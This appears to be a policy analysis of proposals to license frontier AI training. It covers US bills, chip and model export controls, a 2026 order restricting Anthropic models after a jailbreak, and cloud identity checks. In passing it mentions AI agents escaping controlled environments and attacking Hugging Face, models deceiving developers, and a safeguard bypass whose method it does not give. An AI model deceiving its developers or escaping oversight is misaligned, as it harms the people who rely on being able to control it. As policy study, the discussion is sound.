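The White House later moved in the other direction. President Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May 2026 but pulled back because he feared it would hurt American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The order he signed on 2 June disclaims mandatory licensing. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, interprets that disclaimer as support for working with the industry instead of prescribing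 rules. An essay from the Hoover Institution describes the administration as less consistent, since some of its senior economic advisers have favoured more intervention.

The leading developers accepted the voluntary approach. Google and Microsoft had agreed in May to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. OpenAI and the other companies agreed to much less in the September White House accord than Altman had endorsed in 2023, but signing it does not mean that they would oppose a licence.

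## Bills before the United States Congress

Congress could pass a law requiring a licence to train frontier AI models. Members of both parties have introduced bills on frontier AI since 2024, but none had become law by late November 2026. The table compares three of these bills.

| | S. 5616 (2024) | S. 2938 (2025) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, H.R. 10538 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | developers of models above 10^26 operations, owners of very large data centres, sellers of chips and cloud computing | developers of models above 10^26 operations | anyone building superintelligence, and developers of "advanced" AI |
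| Does it restrict training or release? | release, with safety and security standards for training | release | both |
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Energy Department runs the tests but cannot reject a model for its results | a new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Legal test | risks to national security that the developer has not reduced enough | whether the developer took part in the testing | a ban on superintelligence, and rules the department would write for other advanced AI |
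| Penalty | up to $1 million a day, up to 10 years in prison | at least $1 million a day | up to 20 years in prison, closure of the company |
| Effect on state law | no provision | no provision | not mentioned in the sponsors' summary |

### S. 5616 and the power to forbid a release

Mitt Romney, a Republican, introduced S. 5616 in the Senate on 19 December 2024 with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent. It lapsed about two weeks later, when that Congress ended. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department and authorised $50 million to carry out the law. That is about 7% of what Marlowe Labs, the invented company with 100,000 chips, would pay for its final training run.

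The owner of a very large data centre would have had to report its location and ownership. Companies selling advanced chips or cloud computing would have had to check their foreign customers and report any who might endanger national security. They would also have had to record each customer's name, internet address and ultimate owners, and where the customer meant to use the product.

Officials would have learned little about Marlowe from these rules. Its cloud company would have reported the building but not who was renting the chips, and because Marlowe is American, nobody would have had to check it. Officials would have learned of the run mainly from Marlowe itself. Developers would have had to follow federal standards for reducing dangerous abilities during training and for protecting the weights, and report on how they did so.

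The bill's definitions made even that uncertain. A "developer" included anyone taking steps to start a covered training run, but a covered model had to be accessible to users in the United States. A model still in training has no users outside the company, so Marlowe's lawyers could have argued that the bill imposed no duties on Marlowe until it released the model.

Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to run a test designed by the office and send in the results. The office could then have opened a review of up to 90 days. It could have forbidden the release if the model's chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security had not been reduced enough. It could not have required tests for other risks, such as a model deceiving its developer.

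The office would have judged how much risk a model added by comparing what a person could do with it to what they could do without any covered frontier model, so a developer could not have defended a dangerous model by pointing out that competitors already sold similar ones. This baseline would have addressed the problem of many releases that each add a little risk, but the office might have kept one model off the market while equally dangerous ones stayed on it.

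A more serious gap in S. 5616 was that it did not expressly make developers wait for the office's review before releasing a model. The bill banned the release of a model that the office had already prohibited, but a company could have sent in its test results and published the weights the next day, before the office could act. The Commerce Secretary might have closed this gap with regulations on timing, which the bill allowed but did not require.

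If the office prohibited a model, its developer could ask for a second review and then appeal to the Commerce Secretary. Each step could take another 90 days, so the whole process might last nine months. By then, someone else might have published an equally capable model, since open-weight models have recently lagged the frontier by about four months on Epoch AI's general index.

The maximum fine of $1 million a day was less than a seventh of what Marlowe pays for its chips. Its executives would probably have worried more about the prison sentence of up to 10 years for knowingly releasing a prohibited model.

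### S. 2938 and a test that nobody can fail

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a Senate bill, would require the Energy Department to test advanced models. Its sponsor, Republican Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing framework with a Democratic colleague in 2023. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket, and the Energy Secretary could change that definition only with Congress's approval. This would prevent officials from extending the law on their own but make it hard to keep the threshold up to date.

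Developers would have to take part in the testing programme and hand over whatever the department requested, including the model's code, training data and weights. Testers would try to get around the model's safeguards at least as skilfully as real attackers would. They would look for problems including loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and attempts by the model to deceive people.

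A developer that refused to take part could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. For developers that took part, the department would report the risks it found and recommend safeguards, but the bill gives it no power to forbid a release because of poor results. S. 2938 is weaker than S. 5616 in this respect, although it requires much more information.

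The duty to take part could begin before training, because the bill counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to start a run. Marlowe would have to answer the department's questions at that stage, but it could train without waiting for approval. The department would hold copies of the weights of the best American models, which would give spies another place to steal them.

Hawley's bill would use a testing programme to inform permanent rules. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend to Congress a system of federal oversight, including licensing requirements and automatic monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. The programme would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, and the bill names nationalisation as one of them. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed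 it.

This order is reasonable because officials would see real test results before deciding what should lead to a refusal. But for at least a year, the government could do little about a dangerous result unless it used other powers. The idea has some support beyond Hawley's bill. A summary from the Office of Sen. Blackburn, another Republican, describes an Energy Department programme of the same name within a broader proposal that also covers children's safety online.

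### The Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act

The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) posted a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, dated June 2026. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) followed in the House of Representatives. Much of the draft's vocabulary also appears in California's SB 53. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the draft's defined terms include "frontier developer", "large frontier developer", "critical safety incident" and "frontier AI framework".

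The draft also defines independent verification organisations, which resemble the outside bodies that California will credential under SB 813. It defines an acceptable level of catastrophic risk mitigation, which suggests that someone would have to judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough, not just whether it had published them. Separate definitions of "material" and "substantial" modification suggest that the drafters also considered companies that alter existing models.

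The summary's key terms include no licence or permit, so the draft looks more like a disclosure law with outside checks than a licensing law. The draft would also formally establish CAISI, the government's testing centre, within the Commerce Department by statute, making it harder for a later administration to close CAISI or change its purpose.

### Stopping a developer in an emergency

Anthropic produced its own draft in October 2026. It would allow a court order only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The figures are close to those New York and California use to define a catastrophic risk, but the draft also requires the risk to be imminent.

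A licence would require a developer to persuade officials that its plans were safe before it started, whereas Anthropic's test would let it carry on unless someone showed a court that a disaster was close. The test protects companies from officials who dislike them or act on vague fears. It would also make the power almost useless against a planned training run, because nobody could show what an untrained model was about to do.

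Even the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have met the test, because the known harm was too small. A lawyer could argue that the agents might have gone on to attack a hospital or a power company, but a judge would want evidence that such an attack was about to happen. The test is better suited to a model that is already doing serious harm than to one a company has failed to contain.

The AI Kill Switch Act was also before Congress. Judging by its title, it concerns shutting down systems that are already running, not deciding who may build them.

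### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, presented a bill on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet department had written safety rules.

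*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses a stricter version of the first definition, under which the system must exceed human performance across most domains.

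The difference could decide whether the ban covers models already on sale. Current models match or beat people on many written tests, so a prosecutor could argue that they meet the summary's definition. The definition in the release would be harder to meet. S. 2938 also defines superintelligence, but only to tell the Energy Department what to look for. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a system must have every listed characteristic, or be easy to modify so that it does, to meet that definition.

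Sanders and Casar would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, alter it or make it inoperable, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

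The bill's penalties are the harshest in any of these bills. People who recklessly break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could lose its authorisation to operate, along with assets and intellectual property connected with the violation. The bill could also bar individual employees from the industry for 10 years (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*).

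### Whether the ban bill includes a licence to train

Press accounts differ on the rules that would follow the pause. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, mentions federal approval before deployment. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. According to Tom's Guide, they would need authorisation to develop or distribute a covered model, and then a separate approval to deploy it. Wilkins, who cites the bill's language, describes a permit to work on advanced AI.

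These accounts are compatible if the bill has two stages and some reporters described only the second. The bill would then require both a licence to train and approval to release, much like the scheme in *Certified Safe*. This reading is more likely, because the two most detailed accounts of the development stage both mention permission. However, the first stage would be a licence only if the department could reject a company's plan. If the company only had to submit one, the stage would be a disclosure rule. The sponsors' summary does not settle this, since it mentions only "model review processes" for safe development and deployment.

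According to Roll Call, the department would write the rules on plans and approvals. Wilkins reports that its secretary would define "advanced" AI and could move the threshold as the technology changed. The secretary could therefore cover a small, efficient model that a fixed compute threshold would miss. But developers would find it hard to know years in advance whether they needed permission, and a hostile secretary could extend the law to companies that Congress did not intend to cover.

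The bill would restrict training in any case, but during the pause developers of advanced AI could not get permission at all. The pause would have no set end date and would last until the new department was running and had finished its rules. S. 5616 allowed one year for writing its regulations. If the new department needed as long, foreign developers who had been four months behind could end the year eight months ahead, unless they depend on copying American models.

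### The arguments over a ban and a pause

Sanders argues that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced systems. He fears a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. Casar objects to companies setting their own limits according to how much risk they are willing to take, which he says no other industry does. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said, speaking for himself, the most likely outcome of the current path was an "existential catastrophe for humanity".

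Scholz and his colleagues know how these systems are built, so their support is a warning worth taking seriously. But it does not measure the risk, and the employees who signed are not a random sample of their companies. The break-ins of July 2026 are stronger evidence for Sanders's point about control, though they do not show that only a halt to development would have prevented them.

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake". He argued that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Casar replied to such criticism that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he too hopes for medical breakthroughs. Whether the bill would leave room for those breakthroughs depends on how the department defines advanced AI.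 A model that predicts how proteins fold is far from superintelligence, but one that helps design proteins for medicines might also help someone design a biological weapon, and the bill's list of precursor characteristics could then apply to it.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes a related objection that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The press release gives this some support, since it claims that current models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and automate AI research. Even more models can deceive people, since almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if asked. A narrower definition could meet the objection, for example by covering only models that deceive their own developers to escape control.

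Other critics agree that the danger is real but disagree with the bill's response to it. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a "more measured approach". He had already urged President Trump and President Xi Jinping of China to reach a deal that each side could verify and enforce. According to Casar, some people in the technology industry also oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements, but the American pause would not depend on them.

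President Trump rejects the premise. He told the United Nations General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he described superintelligence as a race that the United States was winning. If he is right about the race, a pause would do more harm than delaying a few products. But a country can also lose by being the first to build a system it cannot control, which the race argument does not cover.

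### Whether a federal law should replace state laws

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws. A federal law might set a minimum that states could add to, or it might forbid states to regulate the same subject. Neither S. 5616 nor S. 2938 contains a provision on pre-emption. State laws would generally survive either bill unless a company could not obey both the state and federal laws, or a court found that the state law obstructed Congress's purpose.

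Republicans first tried to override state laws without replacing them with federal duties. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove that provision. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told his advisers to draft legislation that would override state laws that conflict with his policy. The order itself could not repeal any state law.

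The argument for one national rule is that following several state rules is expensive, since states set different deadlines for reporting incidents and could count training compute differently. Testing a model separately for each state would also add little, because the model is the same wherever its customers live. But the cost is small for the largest developers. A company that spends $720 million on a training run can afford to file similar reports in three states, and it can satisfy all their deadlines by meeting the shortest one.

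Supporters of state laws reply that states are the only American governments with binding safety rules for frontier developers. If Congress overrode those rules and relied on the voluntary federal framework, developers would have fewer duties than they do now. A federal law modelled on California's would instead preserve most of the disclosure duties. It might still remove New York's ban on developing a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which is the state provision closest to a condition on training.

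A federal minimum would avoid that loss but not give companies the single set of rules they want. Congress could compromise by making reporting forms and deadlines uniform while leaving states free to investigate companies and enforce their general laws. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on such laws, so the wording of an override clause would matter a great deal to the state.

### The November 2026 elections and the end of the session

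Wilkins reports that Democrats won a majority in Congress in November 2026. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, wants the party to start "on day one" with a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Ted Lieu, one of the party's leaders in the House, criticised Republicans for letting the industry "run wild". Wilkins is unsure whether more moderate Democrats will support the Sanders and Casar bill, which Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is also promoting.

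The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed lapses. The sponsors of S. 2938, the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would then have to reintroduce them under new numbers, and committees would start over. Sponsors can also change the text, so Sanders and Casar could agree on one definition of superintelligence.

The majority party decides which bills get hearings and votes, so proposals that Republican leaders ignored have a better chance of at least being debated. Passing them is much harder, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. President Trump remains in office until January 2029 and opposes restrictions much milder than a pause.

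A bill with Republican support therefore has better prospects than the ban. Hawley and Blackburn have both proposed mandatory testing. In September 2026, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. If those members agree on a measure in 2027, it is more likely to require testing or disclosure than a licence to train.

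## Export controls on chips and on models

The executive branch already runs a licensing system that covers parts of frontier AI, although Congress has not created a licence to train models. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which American goods, software and technical information need an export licence. Since 2022 BIS has used this power to limit which foreign developers can buy the chips for a large training run, and in June 2026 the department applied it to two finished models.

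### How an export control works

Whether a company needs an export licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a technical description, and a chart of the countries for which each item requires a licence. BIS can approve an application, approve it with conditions or refuse it, and for some countries it presumes it will refuse. An item not on the list may still need a licence if, for example, the buyer works for a foreign military intelligence agency.

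Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency (Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). If an American chip company shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer in its California office, the law treats that as an export to India. The rule does not apply to US permanent residents.

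BIS usually changes its controls by publishing a rule. To act faster, it can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company at once and without public comment. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that BIS sent Nvidia such letters about sales to China as recently as 2025.

### Chip controls since October 2022

The first broad controls on AI chips, in October 2022, set two technical limits for sales to China. One was on processing performance:

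processing performance = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each value

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, so it scores roughly 15,800. The rule also set a limit on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because thousands of them have to work together in training. A chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second. The same rule restricted equipment for making advanced chips. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) says the press gave the rule little attention because ChatGPT was not yet a household name.

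| Nvidia chip | Processing performance | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | 2022 rule for China | 2023 rule for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 600 | licence | licence |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | licence | licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | no licence | licence |
| H20 | about 2,400 | 900 | not yet on sale | no licence |

Nvidia made the H800 for China by slowing the H100's chip-to-chip links. In October 2023 BIS stopped using link speed to decide which chips to control, and Nvidia designed the H20, which calculates much more slowly but has fast memory, so it suits running models better than training them. In April 2025 BIS required a licence for the H20 as well. That summer the administration agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue.

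In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, an H100 with more memory, if the government received a 25% cut. A BIS rule the following month replaced the presumption of refusal for such chips with a case-by-case review. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and a seller may ship China no more than half as many as it sells to American customers. The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20, which BIS had restricted nine months before the rule. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed under the presumption of refusal. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 and held up the first H200 orders.

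An H200 performs about 10^15 operations per second, the same as the chips that the fictional Marlowe Labs rents for its training run. A Chinese developer with licences for 100,000 H200s could do a run as large as Marlowe's. BIS can use chip licences to influence the size of a Chinese developer's run, although it never approves the run itself.

### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few limits, most other countries faced caps, and China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained largely shut out.

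The rule also controlled model weights for the first time, covering closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and exempting open-weight models. Marlowe's run of 2.6 × 10^26 operations would have produced controlled weights, so Marlowe would have needed a licence to copy them to a data centre in many countries. It could still have sold foreigners access to a model on its American servers.

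The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, and said the rule had "stifled American innovation". Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded, but the law firm Mayer Brown writes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) that the administration adopted a policy of not enforcing it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also describes the control on weights as unenforced. The difference matters to developers because resuming enforcement of an existing rule is faster than writing a new one.

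### Whether chip controls changed who can train

Chinese developers have got around the controls in several ways, including smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. The median is more than Marlowe's whole cluster, but the chips went to many buyers, and the wide range shows how uncertain the estimate is. Prosecutors have found much smaller numbers. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, or roughly 5,000 chips at about $30,000 each.

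Developers can also get access to controlled chips by renting them in a third country. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described four Chinese engineers who had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data, which they used to build a model on rented Nvidia servers. This was probably legal, because BIS had traditionally treated remote use of a computer as a service, not an export. The interim rule of 16 November 2026 on such rentals came four years after the first chip controls.

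Some developers needed fewer chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China without a licence until October 2023. The run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula, which Marlowe's cluster could do in about 30 hours. Developers can also copy other models through distillation, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of distilling its models.

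Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier despite the controls. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been about four to seven months behind. But the controls may have slowed these developers down. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The small gap suggests that the controls delay developers and raise their costs, but are a poor way to decide who may train at all. It does not prove that the controls failed, because no one can observe how Chinese models would have performed without them.

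### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Digital Applied's *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026), the two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, passed risky questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model. Mythos 5 lacked the cybersecurity filter, and only vetted defenders could use it.

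Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials. On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, that required it to have a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". In the letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

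Americans could still have used the models. But Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so within hours it shut both models down for everyone, including its own foreign staff.

Technical staff from Anthropic met officials on 15 June. On 26 June a second letter dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, according to The Indian Express (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models as well.

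### What such an order could do to a developer's research

The June letter did not forbid Anthropic from training models. But a company uses its latest model to build the next one, and many of the people who do this work in the United States are foreign nationals.

Suppose Marlowe employs 400 researchers, of whom 120 (30%) are foreign nationals without permanent residency, and receives a letter like Anthropic's about its newest model. Marlowe would still be free to train, but those 120 researchers could not test the model, even to fix the fault that worried the government, or use it to write code. If the next stage of training started from the same weights, they could not work on it, because they would have to handle the weights. Marlowe could apply for licences for them, but it would have to keep paying for its chips while it waited. A letter about a model still in training could also disrupt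 the training run.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that export law fits a model's weights better than its other parts. A control on weights alone would not affect ordinary users, because the weights of a model like Fable 5 never leave the company's servers, but it would affect the foreign employees who work with them. The government's safest legal course would therefore do the most damage to research. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could keep out researchers needed to fix a security problem and, in the long run, make it hard for American companies to hire from abroad.

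*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2026) cites a report in The Information that officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models, and that the industry's objections kept the idea out of the executive order of 2 June. It argues instead for vetting people in sensitive jobs under published criteria. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the Anthropic letter had already told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to offer AI companies help with security, including personnel checks.

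Vetting would deal with the risk of espionage better than a ban by nationality, since most foreign researchers are not spies and an American can also steal weights. But companies would have to do the vetting before an emergency, because nobody could vet 120 people over a weekend.

On 16 June, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published Koren, Kurland and Mehta's *The Department of Commerce Restricted Access to Anthropic’s Latest Models*. According to Digital Applied's summary, CSIS called the order an unprecedented use of the 2018 Act, because Commerce had never written a rule to apply this part of it to AI models. The summary also lists three outcomes that CSIS considered possible: Commerce would withdraw the order after negotiations, which CSIS thought most likely; Commerce would start writing a formal rule with permanent thresholds for AI models; or foreign customers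 would turn to open-weight models and other suppliers.

The first prediction came true two weeks later. But a company with many foreign researchers might find a formal rule easier to deal with than a letter that is later withdrawn. If Marlowe knew the threshold, it could apply for its employees' licences while still running small experiments. It cannot prepare for a letter that arrives on a Friday evening three days after a launch, and the June withdrawal covered only the two models named in the letter.

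### Whether using a model counts as an export

The order relied on two provisions. One, in the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter applied to every foreign person, whether or not they had ties to military intelligence. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for such a broad use of the second provision, although it thinks the concern about foreign military intelligence has a factual basis.

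It is less clear whether a company exports a model when a foreigner types a question and reads the reply. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as outside its rules if the user did not receive the underlying technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not clearly have that power already.

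Commerce could answer that distillation lets a user copy a model's abilities. Harvard Law Review doubts that this would persuade a court. The deemed-export rule does not cover finished software, even though a programmer can, with effort, work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that a reply explaining how to attack a computer might be controlled technology, but the letter restricted the whole model and not particular replies.

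Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's authority and restricted protected information. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so the court may never have to decide. Such challenges would not be easy to win anyway. Cremean (2025), in an article on the 2018 Act and AI, argues that courts will uphold agencies' decisions on exports.

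### The government's reasons and the critics' case

Officials gave their reasons mostly through the press. One told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter only after the company refused. The official wanted the model locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), another official blamed the company's "recklessness".

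*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) makes the legal case for officials to stop a suspected leak immediately and argue about the technical details later. Export law has long covered software and knowledge as well as goods, and a company cannot take back information that a foreign government has already obtained.

Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow jailbreak, which revealed a few minor software flaws. It said these flaws were already known and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find them. Anthropic had shown the government the model before release. The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted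 to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The two sides disagreed about how much an attacker could do with the jailbreak, and neither published enough for outsiders to settle the question. That is a good reason to want an independent test before such an order, or soon after it. The order seems to have had little formal review. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed it and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

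Critics also suspected that the administration was retaliating against Anthropic. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* warns that any later administration can now use the same tool against an inconvenient company without having to show actual harm. Even if the officials acted in good faith in June, a licence requirement that applies to one named company has serious weaknesses, because it gives competitors an advantage and leaves other companies unsure what the rules are.

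It is less clear that the order was useless. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, takes the quick reversal as a sign that the government could not sustain a restriction while comparable models were available elsewhere. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* similarly argues that Washington overestimates how unique its technology is, and counts at least four other developers at or near Anthropic's level. The day after the order, Z.ai offered its customers GLM-5.2, and no American licence could restrict that model's open weights. But GLM-5.2 was months behind the best models in cybersecurity, so it was not a full substitute. The government also got commitments from Anthropic about future models, which may have been what it wanted.

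The order also hurt American companies that never received a letter. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute says customers will now expect the government to cut off access to future OpenAI and Google models too. That expectation gives them a reason to keep a second supplier, perhaps a foreign one.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

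On 26 June, the day of the second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had shown officials what the model could do, and they had asked, but not ordered, the company to start this way. OpenAI called this a short-term step and expected to offer the model more widely within weeks.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", CNA reported. The request had no legal force, but OpenAI had a strong reason to agree because it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models for two weeks after refusing a similar one.

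This makes it harder to argue that the government only wanted to punish Anthropic. It also shows how a requirement to get approval before release can develop without a law. The company had no published test to pass, no deadline for officials to answer, and no refusal it could challenge in court.

### China's controls on AI exports

China has its own list of technologies that companies may not export without a licence. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added technology for personalised recommendations and several other uses of AI to the list. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to sell the algorithm that chooses what TikTok users see. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with these rules. Part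 of the worry was that engineers who move abroad take their knowledge with them, much as in an American deemed export.

A Chinese licence requirement for publishing model weights would have a much wider effect. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai offer their weights to anyone, and American companies and researchers run them on their own machines. The rule could not recall copies already downloaded, but it could keep later models from foreign users. It would also slow the spread of dangerous abilities through open weights, which the United States cannot do by licensing its own developers. China would lose some of the foreign users and influence its developers have gained by publishing, but those developers could go on training as before.

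## Identity checks by cloud companies and technical checks on chips

A developer that ignores a duty to declare a training run still needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity to run them. Officials could therefore learn of the run from the cloud company that rents out the chips, the site's power use or the chips themselves. In late 2026, American rules on such checks were aimed mainly at Chinese companies renting American chips abroad. No American rule seems to have required a cloud company to report a large run by an American customer.

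### What a cloud company would ask

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed adapting banks' identity checks for cloud companies. A cloud company would collect a customer's registration documents, the names of its directors, and the identity of its ultimate owners, including anyone who holds at least 25% of it. The company would check these against government registers and ask in general terms what the computing was for. It would also monitor later use, because a customer that rented chips to run a finished model might start training a new one.

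The checks would begin as a customer approached a threshold of total compute, which Egan and Heim suggested setting at about the level used for GPT-4. Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, so they can calculate this total from the customer's bills. Suppose Marlowe Labs, the invented company, orders 100,000 chips for 100 days. At full speed, the chips would perform 8.6 × 10^26 operations, so Marlowe would pass 10^26 even at 12% of that speed. The cloud company would know this when it received the order.

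Under the proposal, cloud companies would report to the Commerce Department only customers that fit a high-risk profile, such as those with strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding, or a request for far more compute than leading models use. Marlowe's run is about half the estimated size of Grok 4's, so its cloud company might check Marlowe, keep the records and report nothing.

A government that wanted to know about every large run would need a broader duty. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which Heim also worked on, suggests that regulators could require cloud companies to report such runs, or forbid them to supply the chips until the customer proves it has notified the government or obtained approval. Under such a ban, cloud companies would be enforcing a licence to train.

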